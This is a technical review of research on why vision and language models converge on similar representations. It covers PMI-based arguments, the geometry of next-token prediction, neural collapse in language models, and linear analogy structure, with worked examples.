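Huh and colleagues prove a condition of this kind. Suppose there are N events, and ρ is the smallest probability ratio between any two different events. The PMIs of different events must all lie within a range of width δ, and none may be above zero. Dot products can then match PMI plus a constant exactly if every event a satisfies

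P(a|a)/P(a) ≥ e^(Nδ) ρ

With 1,000 events and δ = 0.01, the factor e^(Nδ) is about 22,000. If the events are equally common, about 96% of an event's neighbours must be that same event. A δ of 0.01 also means the ratios between different events differ by at most 1%, so a dog would co-occur with a cat hardly more often than with a cement mixer. The embeddings would be almost equally far apart, as class means are after neural collapse. The condition therefore guarantees an exact fit mainly for tables with little structure to recover.

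The condition is sufficient for an exact fit but not necessary. Adding log 1.25 to every PMI gives an exact fit for the four-word language, even though the language doesn't meet the condition. Each word's ratio with itself would have to be at least 102.4 but is 1.6, and *snow* and *ski* co-occur more often than chance, which also violates the condition. Huh and colleagues call their condition somewhat strict and note that convergence doesn't require an exact fit.

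The argument also assumes that both learners have the same best score. HaoChen and colleagues' spectral loss fits the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. In the example with four photographs, the terrier's squared distance to the tabby is 1.78 times its squared distance to the bulldog under the spectral loss, but 2.83 times under InfoNCE. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves for a class of artificial worlds that the two losses lead to the same order of distances, but that the distances themselves differ however much data there is. In the paper's simulations, the order of distances among eight test items matched in none of 96 pairs of learners with 270 million examples, and in 94 of 96 with 17 billion.

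### What a caption leaves out

Real observations aren't one-to-one. A caption omits most of what is in a photograph, so many photographs fit the same caption. Huh and colleagues give the examples of a total solar eclipse, which words can't fully describe, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in an image.

The effect of lost detail depends on which events the observations merge. If captions in the four-word language used *winter* for both snow and skiing, the PMIs would stay the same, because the two events have identical rows. But if captions used *sport* for both skiing and surfing, the PMI of *sport* with every word, including itself, would be zero. An image learner would still place skiing with snow and surfing with the beach, while a text learner would put *sport* halfway between *snow* and *beach*.

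Huh and colleagues reply that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. They suggest a weaker version, in which models should converge if their inputs contain enough information and the models are large enough. Otherwise, the information that the inputs share and the capacity of the models limit how similar the embeddings can become. They leave open whether this limit matters in practice, and point out that CLIP keeps only what images and captions share, yet does well on many purely visual tasks.

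Huh and colleagues tested the idea on photographs with very detailed captions. They used a language model to summarise each caption at several lengths, then compared the embeddings of the summaries with those of the photographs. Longer summaries had embeddings more similar to those of the photographs, as the weaker version predicts.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that missing detail isn't the whole explanation. It tested generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. The similarity between vision and language models stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, when the rank correlation between their distances was still only 51% to 58% of that between good vision models. Different language models had very similar representations at every caption length, so the captions contained fine distinctions that the language models represented consistently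 but the vision models arranged differently. But even 500 words can't fully specify a photograph, so the experiment doesn't test what would happen with a one-to-one description.

### Citations in place of a proof for predictive learners

The derivation covers only contrastive learners, but the language models that Huh and colleagues compare with vision models are predictive. They cite Papyan and colleagues on neural collapse and Roeder and colleagues on linear identifiability to support the claim that predictive learners also recover co-occurrence.

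A fully collapsed classifier reproduces its table of one-hot labels, and that table doesn't show which classes are similar. Such classifiers converge, but to an arrangement that depends on the labels someone chose.

Linear identifiability comes closer to supporting the argument. In the idealised world, if an image model and a text model both predict the next event perfectly, they assign the same probabilities, so under the theorem's conditions their embeddings are equal up to a linear map. Their Gram matrices can still differ. The theorem also doesn't apply to an image classifier and a language model, because one predicts class labels and the other predicts tokens.

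### Colours in pixels and in words

Huh and colleagues illustrate the argument with colours. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels from CIFAR-10 photographs, each pair at most four pixels apart. They rounded the colours to a coarse grid, counted how often each pair of colours occurred together, and calculated the pair's PMI. They defined the dissimilarity of two colours as the highest PMI in the table minus the PMI of that pair. Rounding turned the colours into labels, so the table didn't contain their numerical distances.

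For text, they used 20 colour words from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They put each word into three short sentences, such as "This color is red", and averaged the embeddings. They did this with RoBERTa, a predictive model trained to fill in missing words, and with SimCSE, a version of RoBERTa with additional contrastive training. They measured the dissimilarity of two words as the distance between their embeddings.

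Huh and colleagues then used multidimensional scaling, a standard method, to arrange each set of colours in three dimensions so that the distances matched the dissimilarities as closely as possible. They rotated, shifted, resized and, where necessary, flipped each arrangement to fit CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances correspond to roughly equal perceived differences. Plotted side by side, the arrangements look roughly alike, with similar colours close together.

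The alignment step alone is unlikely to produce such a match, because it adjusts only seven numbers and a possible flip, while 20 points in three dimensions have 60 coordinates. An earlier study had fitted a regression from the word embeddings to CIELAB. Huh and colleagues avoided this because a regression distorts distances and easily overfits 20 examples.

Huh and colleagues show only a visual match, with no score and no comparison with shuffled colours, so we can't tell how close the agreement is or whether RoBERTa or SimCSE comes closer to perception. The two language models also aren't independent, since one started from the other. The image result, which involves no neural network, shows that PMI between nearby pixels contains information about perceived colour, probably because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface. The text result shows that a language model can learn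 a similar arrangement from text alone, but not that its dot products equal PMI. Nobody compared the PMI table for colour words with the one for pixels, so the premise that both modalities have the same table remains untested.

### Larger samples and corrected measures

The main evidence for convergence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten closest images in a vision model and the ten closest captions in a language model, and measured what share of the two lists matched. This share would be about 0.01 for unrelated embeddings and 1 for identical arrangements. Better language models matched better vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other.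 Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means weak agreement or strong agreement plus noise.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) checked the measures of similarity between models. Larger models score higher by chance on some of them, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole Gram matrices. Embeddings with more dimensions have more chance similarity, and models with more layers are more likely to produce a good match when researchers report only the best pair of layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić estimated these effects by shuffling the captions and repeating the whole calculation. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which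 items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

Shi and colleagues found that the correction can remove a real trend, because the chance level of the best pair of layers can grow faster than the score. When they fixed the layers in advance, corrected CKA still rose with model size in all four language model families, so global convergence remains an open question.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested whether shared neighbours are also at similar distances in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They gave each shared neighbour less weight the more its distance differed between the two models. When a mismatch of 1% reduced the weight to 37%, only 5.8% of the original alignment remained. Different losses could explain such a result if they stretched or compressed the distances without changing their order. But Shi and colleagues found that allowing for this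 explained only about 0.1% more of the difference between real vision and language models than simple rescaling did.

Larger samples weakened the evidence from neighbours too. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original pairs but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million others. The score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still about 12,000 times chance, but identical arrangements would have scored 1. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When Koepke and colleagues compared the closest 1% instead of the closest ten, the score for vision and language stayed stable as the sample grew. The ten closest images to a car may be other vehicles in a small sample, but in a large one, a vision model's closest items may be cars in the same pose while a language model's are captions about the same make.

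Images and text seem to share the largest patterns in their tables but not the smaller ones. In an ImageNet experiment, Koepke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the distances in vision and language models when they kept only the three largest patterns of each model. The correlation fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same modality agreed on the smaller patterns, so those patterns weren't just noise.

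The choice of data also affects whether more capable language models match vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues found that, among recent language models, better scores on reasoning tests no longer went with a closer match. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that the trend continues when captions are accurate and informative. For 21 language models, the correlation between alignment and general knowledge was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. These tests used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so they measured only coarse agreement. Alignment with vision had no significant correlation with mathematical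 ability.

Alignment between vision and language also varies by image. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) found up to twice as much alignment on images that different vision models represented similarly.

### Pairs that describe the same scene

Researchers disagree about whether larger models will close the gap between vision and language representations. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap comes from the data, so they expect it to persist at any scale. They found that no linear map fully aligns existing vision and language embeddings.

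Balestriero and LeCun (2026) instead blame the choice of positive pairs in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They study learners that pull positive pairs together while keeping the embeddings equally spread in every direction. They prove that separately trained image and text learners find the same embeddings, up to a rotation, if the positive pairs in both modalities relate the same events with the same frequencies. As in Huh and colleagues' argument, each event must have its own observation in each modality. Balestriero and LeCun also extend the result to many observations per event, as long as each observation identifies its event and positive pairs share only the event.

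In this version, the embeddings contain the largest patterns of the normalised co-occurrence table, and their dot products don't need to equal PMI. The embeddings give each of these patterns equal strength, so a negative eigenvalue does no harm. Even the world of alternating days and nights has a solution, with day at 1 and night at −1. The number of dimensions must let the embeddings keep all or none of any group of patterns that are equally strong in the table, because otherwise different learners could keep different ones. If the two modalities have different positive pairs, the resulting mismatch is at most proportional to the difference between their tables.

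In practice, the pairs differ in what their members share. Image learners usually pair two crops of one photograph, which share its lighting and viewpoint. Balestriero and LeCun describe language models as pairing the beginning of a text with its continuation, which share the author's choice of words. Two captions written separately for one scene share little besides the scene, so training on such pairs does little to make a learner represent wording.

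Their experiments support this explanation. A text model trained on 21.6 million samples, with two descriptions of the same scene as a positive pair, scored 0.109 on the Wikipedia test. Next-token prediction on the same texts needed 900 million samples to reach 0.111. With 900 million samples, a text model with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, while a language model with 72 billion parameters scored 0.154. These scores also come from 1,024 pairs, so they don't show whether better positive pairs would prevent the drop that Koepke and colleagues found in larger samples.

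## How next-token prediction turns shared continuations into geometry, 2024 to 2026

The argument that contrastive scores equal PMI plus a constant doesn't cover language models, which are predictive learners. But in the four-word language, a softmax predictor can use the same vectors as a contrastive learner. Suppose *snow* and *ski* are at 0.833 and *beach* and *surf* are at −0.833, both as contexts and as next words. The scores are then log 2 within each pair and −log 2 across pairs. After *snow*, raising e to the four scores gives 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 5. The softmax therefore gives *ski* a probability of 2/5 = 0.4 and *beach* 0.5/5 = 0.1. These are the true conditional probabilities, so the cross-entropy is at its minimum.

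### Common and rare words

The two learners agree exactly here because all four words are equally common. Suppose the mountain words become more common, so that each cell of the joint table is 0.16 for a pair of mountain words, 0.04 for a pair of sea words and still 0.025 for a mixed pair. *Ski* is now 6.4 times as likely as *surf* after *snow*, and 0.625 times as likely after *beach*.

If the vectors for the next words stay at 0.833 and −0.833, a predictor must place the mountain contexts at 1.11 and the sea contexts at −0.28. A contrastive learner doesn't account for how common the next word is, so it would place them at 0.49 and −0.91. The predictor's positions are all 0.63 higher, but the two groups are 1.40 apart for both learners. Word frequency shifts all the contexts together, which changes their angles from the origin but not the distances between them. A bias for each word could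 absorb this shift, but many language models have no such biases, as Wu and Papyan note in *Linguistic Collapse* (2024).

Frequency also affects how much good predictions reveal about the word vectors. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) uses the Hellinger distance to compare the distributions of contexts in which two words appear. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Its square is one minus the sum of √(pq) over all contexts, where p and q are the probabilities of a context given the first and second word. For *snow* and *ski* the distance is 0. For *snow* and *beach* the sum is 4 × √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.8, so the distance is √0.2 ≈ 0.45.

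Wang proves that this distance lies between two increasing functions of the distance between the word vectors, give or take an error of

√(ε / p)

Here ε is the model's average KL divergence from the true probabilities, and p is the frequency of the rarer word. If ε is 0.0001, the theorem limits the error to 0.1 for a word that makes up 1% of the text. For a word that makes up 0.01%, the limit is 1, which covers the whole range, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A model can predict text very well and still put rare words in the wrong places, because they hardly affect its average loss.

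The theorem also requires the context embeddings to vary in every direction that separates words. Stretching one coordinate of the word vectors and shrinking the same coordinate of the context embeddings by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but can make the two bounds much looser. In a simulation with 16 groups of words, the distances between groups of embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.

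### Contexts that allow the same next words

In real text, most words never follow a given context, unlike in the four-word language, where any word can follow any other. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) therefore treats next-token prediction as classification with sparse soft labels. Each distinct context has one label, which lists how often each word followed that context, and most of its entries are zero.

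Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out the geometry that such labels produce. They assume that the network can give each context any embedding, as in the unconstrained-features model of neural collapse, and that the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are words. They then consider the limit of very weak weight decay.

The loss makes two demands on a context's scores. Among the words that do follow the context, each difference between scores must equal the log ratio of the words' frequencies, which is a finite number. But the words that never follow it should have probability zero, so their scores must fall further and further below the rest. The table of scores therefore splits into two parts:

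scores ≈ sparse part + g × low-rank part

The sparse part contains the frequencies and is zero for excluded words. The low-rank part separates allowed words from excluded ones, and its multiplier g grows without limit as training continues. Weight decay selects the low-rank part with the smallest sum of singular values, which favours tables made of few patterns.

Suppose *snow* follows context A 90% of the time and *ski* follows it 10% of the time. Each follows context B half the time, while *beach* and *surf* each follow context C half the time. The scores are then approximately:

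| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **snow** | g/2 + 1.10 | g/2 | −g/2 |
| **ski** | g/2 − 1.10 | g/2 | −g/2 |
| **beach** | −g/2 | −g/2 | g/2 |
| **surf** | −g/2 | −g/2 | g/2 |

In context A, the scores of *snow* and *ski* always differ by log 9, or 2.20, which is the log of the ratio of their frequencies. As g grows, this difference becomes negligible compared with the rest of the table, and the embeddings of A and B point in increasingly similar directions. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues call this subspace collapse. It affects all contexts that allow the same next words, however different the frequencies of those words are.

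In this example, the low-rank part is simply the table of which words follow which contexts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, after subtracting each column's average. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues prove that this also holds for some very symmetric languages, and find that it is a good approximation in others. The similarity of two contexts is then roughly the dot product of their columns:

number of shared next words − (number allowed by the first × number allowed by the second) / vocabulary size

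The second term is the number of next words they would share by chance. Like PMI, this compares actual overlap with chance overlap, but it ignores frequency, so a word that followed a context once counts as much as one that followed it a thousand times.

If each context allows only one next word, the same theory predicts that the word vectors form the simplex ETF of neural collapse. If every possible set of k words follows exactly one context, the word vectors still form a simplex ETF, and each context vector points in the same direction as the sum of its next words' vectors.

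The experiments used small datasets so that the models could approach the lowest possible loss. In one, a four-layer transformer trained on roughly 400 distinct five-word contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 words. Its embeddings closely resembled those calculated from the data alone. The contexts "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had similar embeddings, and verbs such as *go*, *eat* and *sing* clustered together. A 12-layer model trained on 100 stories gave similar results.

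Large language models don't meet the theory's conditions. They have far fewer dimensions than tokens, and Zhao, Behnia and colleagues acknowledge that current models don't reach the lowest possible loss. The predicted directions also emerge very slowly. In the example with three contexts, A and B are still 32 degrees apart at g = 10, when the model gives *beach* and *surf* a combined probability of about 1 in 22,000 after B. They come within about 10 degrees of each other only at g = 100, when this probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The frequencies should therefore still affect the angles between contexts at any realistic stage of training.

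### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The centred table also suggests which distinctions a language model learns, and in what order. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) call each of the table's singular patterns a concept. A concept assigns a number to every word and context, and the sign of that number shows which side of the distinction the word or context is on.

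One example uses sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", completed with the names of plants and animals. The strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the second separates mammals from other animals. Broad distinctions tend to have larger singular values because more contexts depend on them. Suppose one context allows *snow* and *ski*, another allows *beach* and *surf*, and four more each allow a different one of these words. The pattern that separates the mountain words from the sea words then has a singular value of √3 ≈ 1.73, while the patterns that separate *snow* from *ski* and *beach* from *surf* each have a singular value of 1.

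As with the simplified word2vec, the time to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its singular value if the loss is squared error and the initial weights are small. The model would therefore learn the mountain–sea distinction in 58% of the time it takes to learn the other two. Zhao and Thrampoulidis haven't proved this relationship for cross-entropy, where the patterns affect one another as they grow.

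A two-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy on the plant and animal sentences learned the classes in the predicted order. By epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), it had learned the broad classes of plants and animals. It learned finer ones, such as "lives in water" and "reproduces with pollen", between epochs 40 and 200.

Single patterns from ordinary text are often hard to interpret. Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyzed 10,000 frequent contexts and 1,000 words from TinyStories, and the same number of each from Wikipedia articles. Grouping words by their signs on the five to seven strongest patterns revealed clearer categories. These included past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names in the stories, and months, numbers and units in the articles.

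They also found meaningful groups in GPT-2's word vectors. They took the patterns from these vectors because factorising the full table would have required too much computation, so the result doesn't show that the vectors' patterns match those of the training data.

### When every context occurs only once

Shared next words don't fully explain how language models learn similarity between long contexts. After "San Francisco is famous for its", different documents may continue with *skyscrapers*, *beaches* or *restaurants*, which connects this context to others followed by the same words. But a context of several hundred words almost never occurs twice, so the training data usually contains only one next word for it. Its label is one-hot, and neural collapse predicts that contexts with different next words end up equally far apart, whatever they mean. Yet language models learn that "red" is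 more like "blue" than like "circle", to use the example from *Beyond Co-occurence*.

Zhao and colleagues studied this puzzle in *Structure Before Collapse* with 800 artificial inputs. Each input consists of a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes, such as "768 dark-red small-circle". Each input has one of eight one-hot labels, which is "red circle" in this example.

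The experiments compared the Gram matrix of the embeddings with two ideal tables. The first counts how many attributes two inputs share, from zero to two. The second records only whether they have the same label, which is the pattern neural collapse predicts. In the largest model, with eight layers and 64 dimensions, the embeddings clearly reflected the first table at epoch 30 and had moved towards the second by epoch 10,000. In some models, the correlation with the first table came close to 1 before it fell. The same rise and fall appeared when the comparison left out pairs with the same label, so the early similarity wasn't just a side effect of inputs grouping by label.

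The results were similar for two more elaborate languages. In one, the subject and verb together determined the possible objects, and some verb types were much more common than others. In the other, the sentence's tree structure determined which earlier word mattered. In this second language, the semantic pattern appeared later, and models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of it than wider models did.

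A simple model helps explain the early phase. It adds up the vectors of an input's tokens, scales the sum to length one, and uses the result to predict the label. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the starting weights, the first step of gradient descent makes inputs that share attributes more similar. But if training reaches the lowest possible loss, the embeddings form a simplex ETF. Without the scaling, they keep the semantic arrangement.

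Each complete input has a one-hot label, but parts of the inputs still share labels. The tokens "dark-red" and "light-red" both occur with all four red labels, so they have similar rows in a table of tokens and labels. With six shades and 800 inputs, each shade appears in about 133 inputs, while each number appears in only one. Each step therefore gives the simple model far more evidence about the shades than about the numbers. The numbers eventually let it place each input separately, as the simplex ETF requires, so the geometry comes first from the co-occurrences of parts of the input and later from those of complete inputs.

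### Pairs of words before longer sequences

If language models also begin with parts of their contexts, their early training should depend mostly on short word sequences, which do recur. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) tested this by comparing models' predictions with simple word statistics throughout training. The predictions first approached overall word frequencies, then moved away from them towards bigram probabilities, which depend only on the previous word, and later moved away from those too. A bigram table is a co-occurrence table with a window of one word, and its labels are soft because many words can follow the same word.

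*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) found the same order in transformers trained on artificial sequences, each with its own statistics that the model had to infer from the sequence. The transformers first used the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs and finally of triples. Their loss stayed nearly constant for long periods and then dropped suddenly as they moved to the next stage.

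Transformers are also more likely to miss longer patterns. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained them on a mixture of sequences in which the next token depended on either the previous token (a pair) or the previous three (a four-token pattern). The models learned the pairs even when those sequences were a small part of the mixture. As the share of pair sequences rose, the models took longer to learn the four-token patterns and tended to predict the next token in those sequences from the previous token alone. A model with 30-dimensional embeddings learned the pairs but never the four-token patterns, while all wider models eventually learned both.

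These experiments make it likely that, early in training, language models mainly learn co-occurrences that different contexts share. But the experiments measured predictions, not embeddings, so they don't show directly that these co-occurrences produce the semantic geometry.

### Collapse in real language models

The late phase in *Structure Before Collapse* came after thousands of passes through the same 800 inputs. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so they have little chance to memorise each context separately. Zhao and colleagues leave open how their results carry over to training on fresh data. They also point out that the first few tokens of every document still form short contexts with soft labels, whose influence nobody has measured.

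Wu and Papyan looked for signs of neural collapse in transformers with up to 205 million parameters, trained on TinyStories for one, three or ten epochs. The models had at most 1,024 dimensions, too few to form a simplex ETF of the data's 29,233 different tokens. The tokens also varied greatly in frequency, and similar contexts often had different continuations. For example, more than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three-quarters of these.

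For each token, Wu and Papyan averaged the embeddings of all the contexts that preceded it. In larger models and after more training, these averages were spread more evenly over the hypersphere, and the token whose average was nearest to a context's embedding was more often the token the model predicted. But the output vectors did not become more closely aligned with the averages as the models grew.

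They also trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in data order. Copies with more evenly spread averages tended to predict new text better. The evenness of the averages explained about 49% of the variation in loss, while within-token spread explained 19%. The copies were all the same size, so model size can't explain these correlations, but they don't show that collapse improves a model.

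Wu and Papyan also reported that the embeddings preceding each token became much less spread out in larger models. Their measure divides this spread by the squared distance between averages, which makes it independent of scale, but then divides by the squared distance again. Doubling the length of every embedding therefore cuts the measure to a quarter without changing the geometry. Wu and Papyan found that the averages grow longer in wider models, so part of the apparent drop in spread may only be growth in length. Abrahao (2026) reports in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the same extra division produced a false trend with model size in an earlier version of that work.

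Abrahao instead measured shares of the total variance, which don't depend on scale, in 14 published models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance was between contexts that preceded the same token. Complete neural collapse would reduce this share to zero. In the same 13 models, 4% to 13% was between tokens of the same category, and 4% to 12% was between ten broad categories of tokens. The exception was GPT-2 XL, whose category averages lay almost on one line. Larger models didn't consistently have more or less category structure.

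Abrahao also shows that a common test for a simplex ETF is invalid. If K vectors of equal length sum to zero, their average pairwise cosine is always −1/(K−1), even when the individual cosines vary widely. The average cosine after centring is therefore almost no evidence of whether the angles are equal.

### Why contexts cannot merge completely

Abrahao argues that the remaining variance isn't unfinished collapse but information that the model needs. To predict *snow* after some contexts and *ski* after others, it must give those contexts different embeddings. For a category of two words, Abrahao proves that the average squared distance of the contexts from their mean is at least

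16 q(1 − q) I / D²

Here q is the average probability of the first word within the category, I is the mutual information between the context and the choice of word, and D is an upper limit on the distance between the two words' output vectors. If *snow* has a probability of 90% after half of the contexts and 10% after the rest, q is 0.5 and I is 0.368, so the lower limit on the contexts' spread is 1.47/D². The two words' scores must differ by 2.20 in one direction or the other, so the spread must in fact be at least 4.83/D².

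Abrahao tested the underlying inequality, which sets a lower limit on the variance of the difference between two words' scores, on 286 pairs of words in four models. It held for every pair, but the median variance was 21 times the lower limit. In larger categories, tokens' average embeddings were more spread out where the choice between tokens depended more on context. The degree of this dependence in one model also predicted the spread in another, with a median rank correlation of 0.76 over grammatical categories. The total variance within categories didn't follow this pattern. The inequality has not yet been proved for more than two words.

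The title *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* is too strong, because the lower limit applies to absolute distances and shrinks as the output vectors grow longer. The limit allows subspace collapse, since the scores for contexts A and B can keep the required difference while their embeddings become long and almost parallel. Current models don't show this collapse, since most of their measured variance is still between contexts that precede the same token.

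### Category structure during training

Category structure also faded during training in Pythia, a family of real language models, as it did in the artificial ones. Abrahao measured the share of variance between categories using Pythia's many public early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The share started at about 0.03, rose sharply between steps 32 and 64, and peaked at 0.15 to 0.21 within the first 512 steps. It then fell to about 0.06 between steps 4,000 and 32,000.

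This early rise and fall resembles the one in *Structure Before Collapse*, but the cause seems different. In the artificial languages, inputs with the same label moved closer together late in training. In Pythia, the share of variance between contexts preceding the same token grew from about 0.67 at the peak of category structure to more than 0.83, so the models were distinguishing contexts more finely rather than merging them by label.

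Category structure also partly returned in four of the six Pythia sizes, where its share later rose to between 1.5 and 1.8 times its minimum. Abrahao then tested the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2, another open language model, against four criteria chosen in advance, and it met three. The share in OLMo-2 was 0.201 after about one billion tokens, 0.083 after 21 billion, 0.124 after 1.3 trillion and 0.108 after 4 trillion.

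The categories came from the final checkpoint, which alone could make late checkpoints look more structured. But grammatical categories defined without the model gave a similar curve for OLMo-2, which peaked at 0.128, fell to 0.050 and recovered to 0.084. Abrahao suggests that the structure returns because predicting which kind of word comes next still depends on it, though no experiment has tested this by changing the training. One Pythia model, with a billion parameters, did not recover and ended at 0.046, which Abrahao cannot explain.

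## Why concepts form parallelograms, circles and trees, 2013 to 2026

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues tested word2vec on analogies. If we subtract the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and add the vector for *woman*, the word nearest to the result is often *queen*. This works when the step from *man* to *king* has about the same length and direction as the step from *woman* to *queen*, so that the four embeddings form a parallelogram.

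How often word vectors solve analogies depends on the test. GloVe vectors solved 75% of one set but less than 30% of a larger set, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

### What "linear" means

The linear representation hypothesis, which extends the idea behind these analogies to neural networks in general, is that networks encode concepts as directions. In the strong version, every concept a network uses has a direction, and in the weak version, some do. Language models that place the days of the week on a circle are a counterexample to the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because no single counterexample contradicts it. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a testable claim must specify the model, the layer, the concept and the dataset.

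In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues distinguished three senses of "linear" for concepts with two values, such as male and female. In the subspace sense, pairs that differ only in the concept, such as *king*–*queen* and *man*–*woman*, are separated by parallel vectors. In the measurement sense, a linear classifier can predict the concept's value from the embedding. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the embedding changes the concept in the model's output. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable choice of dot product unifies the three senses. For other concepts, one sense can hold while another fails. In many models, years lie on a curve, yet a linear probe can still predict the year from the embedding.

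### Attributes that multiply

Early explanations of analogies started from probability ratios, as GloVe did. Suppose that for every context word, the ratio of its probability near *king* to its probability near *queen* is the same as the ratio for *man* and *woman*. Then the embeddings of these four words form an exact parallelogram if they reproduce the full PMI table. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derived the parallelogram from PMI, with explicit error terms for imperfect matches. But these explanations leave open why language has such ratios and why low-dimensional embeddings preserve them.

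*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) answers both questions with a simple model of language. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or male, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. If an attribute's two values are equally common, sharing a value multiplies the probability ratio of two words by 1 + s, and differing multiplies it by 1 − s, where s is the strength of the attribute.

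Suppose royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender a strength of 0.2. *King* and *queen* share royalty but not gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. The full table of ratios is:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king** | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| **queen** | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| **man** | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| **woman** | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

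Because the table is a product of one small table per attribute, its eigenvectors are products too. The flat pattern has eigenvalue 4, royalty has 2.4 and gender has 0.8. The fourth pattern, royalty times gender, is +1 for *king* and *woman* and −1 for *queen* and *man*, and has eigenvalue 0.48.

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each PMI is one term for royalty plus one term for gender, so the eigenvalue of the combined pattern falls to exactly zero. Royalty now has eigenvalue 2.77 and gender 0.81. *King* is at (0.833, 0.450), *queen* at (0.833, −0.450), *man* at (−0.833, 0.450) and *woman* at (−0.833, −0.450). These points form a rectangle, and *king* − *man* + *woman* equals *queen*.

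If we factorise the ratios instead and keep all four patterns, the combined pattern spoils the analogy, because the result of the arithmetic is closer to *king* (1.13 away) than to *queen* (1.39 away). With more attributes, the ratio table has many more combined patterns, while the PMI table of a language with d attributes never has more than d + 1 patterns. This is why a few dimensions are enough for analogies, and why extra dimensions can harm embeddings built from ratios. Korchinski and colleagues found that the logarithm did better than the plain ratio on Wikipedia text and the standard set of 19,544 analogies, as expected from the model.

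Real vocabularies contain only a few of the possible combinations of attributes, and real counts are noisy. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise to the counts. Analogies still worked very well once the embeddings had at least 12 dimensions.

The model also explains the surprising 2020 finding that analogies still work after researchers remove every sentence containing both words of a pair such as *king* and *queen*. With eight attributes, deleting all pairs that differ only in gender changes 256 of the 65,536 entries in the table. The other entries still reflect the gender of every word, so the largest patterns hardly change. Deleting the corresponding entries from the Wikipedia table reduced accuracy only slightly.

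Korchinski and colleagues see their model as an alternative to Arora and colleagues' random-walk model, which assumes that word vectors point in all directions about equally. That assumption would make the leading eigenvalues of the PMI table nearly equal, but the measured eigenvalues vary widely. Korchinski and colleagues' model leaves out words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and attributes that belong to a hierarchy.

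### Directions that come from training

Parallel steps in a predictive learner may also come from how it is trained. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) study a model in which each next word corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts. The preceding text settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so *king* and *queen* are both possible.

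Their first theorem is close to the co-occurrence explanation. If, in each context that leaves gender open, the odds of the male word against the female word are the same for every pair, then the steps between the pairs' output vectors are parallel within the space spanned by these contexts' embeddings. The reason is the same as for the steps from *easy* to *easiest* and from *lucky* to *luckiest*. Independent concepts always satisfy the condition on the odds.

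The second argument concerns contexts that determine a word's gender. If a context rules out male words, training keeps lowering the score of *king*, which lengthens the difference between the output vectors of *king* and *queen*. In such problems, gradient descent is known to approach the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. The difference between *man* and *woman* has to separate the same contexts, so it turns towards the same direction. When training also adjusts the contexts' embeddings, the difference between male and female contexts turns that way too.

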